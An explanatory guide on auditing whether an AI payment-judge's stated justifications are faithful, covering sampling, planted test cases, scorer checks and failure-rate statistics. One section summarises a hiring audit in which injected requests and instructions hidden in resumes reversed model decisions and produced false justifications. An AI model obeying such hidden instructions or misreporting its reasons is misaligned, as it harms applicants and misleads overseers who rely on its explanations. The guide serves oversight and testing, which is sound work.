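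So a reviewer should see the record alongside the justification, and perhaps the best argument against the verdict. Even then, the reviewer's approval is not a test of whether the justification is faithful. These experiments mostly measured whether people noticed wrong answers, and a correct verdict can still come with a false reason.

### Running the audit

Suppose a company wants to know whether it can rely on the reasons its judge model gives for denying payments. The audit could test whether, for payments that version 3 of the judge denied in October, changing a fact cited in the justification changes the verdict more often than a harmless edit does. A general claim that the justifications are faithful would be too broad to test. The plan should also define what counts as a failure before anyone sees the results, because the choice of metric can change the outcome.

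Next, the auditor should draw a separate sample for each type of verdict. If the gate allows 98% of payments, a single random sample of 200 verdicts will contain only about four denials. High-stakes cases may need their own sample too. Suppose the auditor finds 3 failures in 100 routine denials and 9 in 100 large ones. If large payments make up 10% of all denials, the overall failure rate for denials is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 9%, or 3.6%. Pooling the two samples would wrongly give 6%.

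The auditor then reruns each case unchanged to measure how much the verdict varies by chance. If the system applies written rules, one rerun is enough. A justification that cites a fact missing from the record fails without further runs. Each remaining case takes 80 runs: 20 unchanged, 20 with a harmless edit, and 20 for each of two cited facts. A sample of 200 cases would need up to 16,000 runs.

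The auditor adds planted cases, whose true reasons are known, to find out what the test misses. The auditor can make these by instructing a copy of the judge to deny payments for a specific reason, confirming that it does so, and attaching a justification that gives a different reason. The auditor also needs planted cases with true justifications. If the test wrongly flags 5% of these, it would report about 10 failures in a sample of 200 even if every justification were faithful. The planted cases should look like the real ones, and whoever scores the results shouldn't know which are which.

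Finally, a person should check some of the automated scoring. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that checking one rationale costs $0.60 with three people and $0.017 with a language model. But in 33 of the 42 cases where the model and the people disagreed, the model rejected a rationale that most of the people had accepted. In an audit, that kind of error would make the justifications look worse than they are.

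A scorer can also distort comparisons between judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used software to infer each judge's verdict from its rationale. The software's agreement with human annotators ranged from 54% for one judge to 95% for another, so a difference between two judges' scores might reflect a difference in how well the software reads their rationales. The software also scored rationales for correct verdicts as more consistent than those for wrong ones (79.1% against 70.1%), but the annotators found no such gap.

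Adding more automated scorers may not help, because they can share the same errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did about how comprehensive a piece of legal reasoning was. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average. (The annotators themselves agreed so little that their average is a shaky standard.)

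The human check should cover every kind of case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), annotators read 99 reasoning traces, split evenly across three models and across three ways of asking for a verdict. They agreed with the automated labels 79% to 89% of the time, depending on the question. In the payment audit, a person should read every reported failure and a random selection of the passes, without seeing the automated scores.

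### Working out the failure rate

The figures in this part are invented. The auditor tests a simple random sample of 200 denials, and 12 justifications fail, which is 6%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.06$, $n=200$ and $z=1.96$, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. It covers only sampling error, not errors in the test. It also assumes independent cases, so if most of the 200 denials came from one agent retrying the same payment, the real uncertainty would be much greater.

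An audit that finds no unfaithful justifications may have missed some. If 1% of all justifications were unfaithful, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. An auditor who finds none in 300 cases can therefore say only that the rate is probably below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

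The planted cases allow a correction for what the test misses. If *d* is the share of planted failures that the test finds and *f* is the share of faithful justifications that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{true rate}\approx\frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{d-f}$$

If the test finds 30 of 50 planted failures and raises no false alarms, the estimate rises from 6% to 0.06/0.60, or 10%. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, the corrected estimate would be 6.9%. The detection rate is also uncertain, since finding 30 of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 72%. Even with no false alarms, that uncertainty alone puts the corrected estimate between 8% and 13%. Dividing by 0.60 also raises the upper limit for the clean sample of 300 from 1% to about 1.7%.

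Some cases may be impossible to test, and leaving them out can hide a problem. If 12 of the 200 justifications fail and another 20 can't be tested, anywhere from 6% to 16% of the sample could be unfaithful, even if the test makes no errors.

### An audit that limits its claim

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), an audit of hiring systems, is a good example of carefully limiting an audit's claims. The researchers had four open models screen resumes for 14 jobs. They then added requests from people with no authority to change the rules, or hid instructions in the resumes, and checked whether each decision and its stated reasons still agreed with the resume and the permissions. They call this agreement "fidelity" and state that it doesn't show whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

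In 2,191 comparisons, the model's original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and all 93 had a new problem in the justification. For example, one model changed its assessment of a missing qualification from "not met" to "met" although the resume hadn't changed. An auditor can prove such a reason is false without knowing the model's internals.

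The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because there is hardly any legitimate reason to reverse the decision if neither the resume nor the permissions have changed. Under this check, even "shortlisted because the user asked" would presumably count as a problem, since the user had no authority to ask. The limit on the claim matters because that reason might still be faithful.

The other 2,098 decisions stayed the same, but 8 of them also had new justification problems. A company that investigated only changed decisions would have missed these. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, had no such problems in 609 unchanged decisions. The usual approximation would put its rate below 0.5%, but the tests of unauthorized requests used only 56 resumes, so the comparisons aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that bound implies.

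Roy and colleagues also warn that changing the model, the prompt, the screening rules or the permissions can invalidate an earlier result. An audit report should therefore name the exact configuration it covers and the changes that would require a new test.

### Wording the findings

For the payment audit, the main result could read: "Of 200 randomly sampled denials, 12 had justifications that failed the test (6%, 95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%). The test found 30 of 50 planted failures and raised no false alarms, so the true rate is probably closer to 10%." Findings on individual cases need the same care, as in these invented examples.

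When the evidence supports a justification:

> The justification cites the new recipient. The gate allowed the payment in 17 of 20 runs with a known recipient, compared with 2 of 20 each for the unchanged request and a version with a harmless edit. This evidence supports the claim that the new recipient influenced this verdict. The audit did not test every other fact.

The operator can rely on that reason when handling this case, for example by confirming the recipient's identity and resubmitting the payment. The finding doesn't show that the denial was right, or that later justifications that mention a new recipient will be faithful. The operator should keep the test results with the decision and repeat the test after any change to the judge or its prompt.

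When the evidence contradicts it:

> The justification cites the new recipient. The gate denied the original request in 18 of 20 runs, and it also denied the payment in 18 of 20 runs with a known recipient. When the currency was different but the recipient was still new, it allowed the payment in 17 of 20 runs. These results contradict the claim that the new recipient decided this verdict and indicate that the currency strongly influenced it.

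The operator should add a dated correction to the original justification without deleting it, and tell anyone who acted on that justification, starting with any agent still trying to fix the wrong problem. A person should then decide separately whether the denial was right. If company policy doesn't allow the currency to affect the decision, engineers need to fix the judge as well as its justifications, and search for other payments it denied for the same reason. If a test disproves the stated reason without identifying another, the report should leave the cause open, as courts do when they find that an employer's reason was false.

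When nobody can test it:

> The judge's justification for denying this payment cites the new recipient. The developer has since withdrawn that version of the judge, and the current version denies the payment in only 9 of 20 runs. We therefore cannot determine whether the new recipient influenced the original verdict, and we count this finding as neither a pass nor a failure.

If a justification can't be tested, the operator should find out why, label it "untested" wherever it appears, and have a person decide the payment again if the stakes are high. Saving the full input and the model version would help with future cases, as would a contract that keeps old versions available for an agreed period. If the gate can't meet those conditions for high-stakes payments, the company can use written rules or a person to decide them until the gate can.
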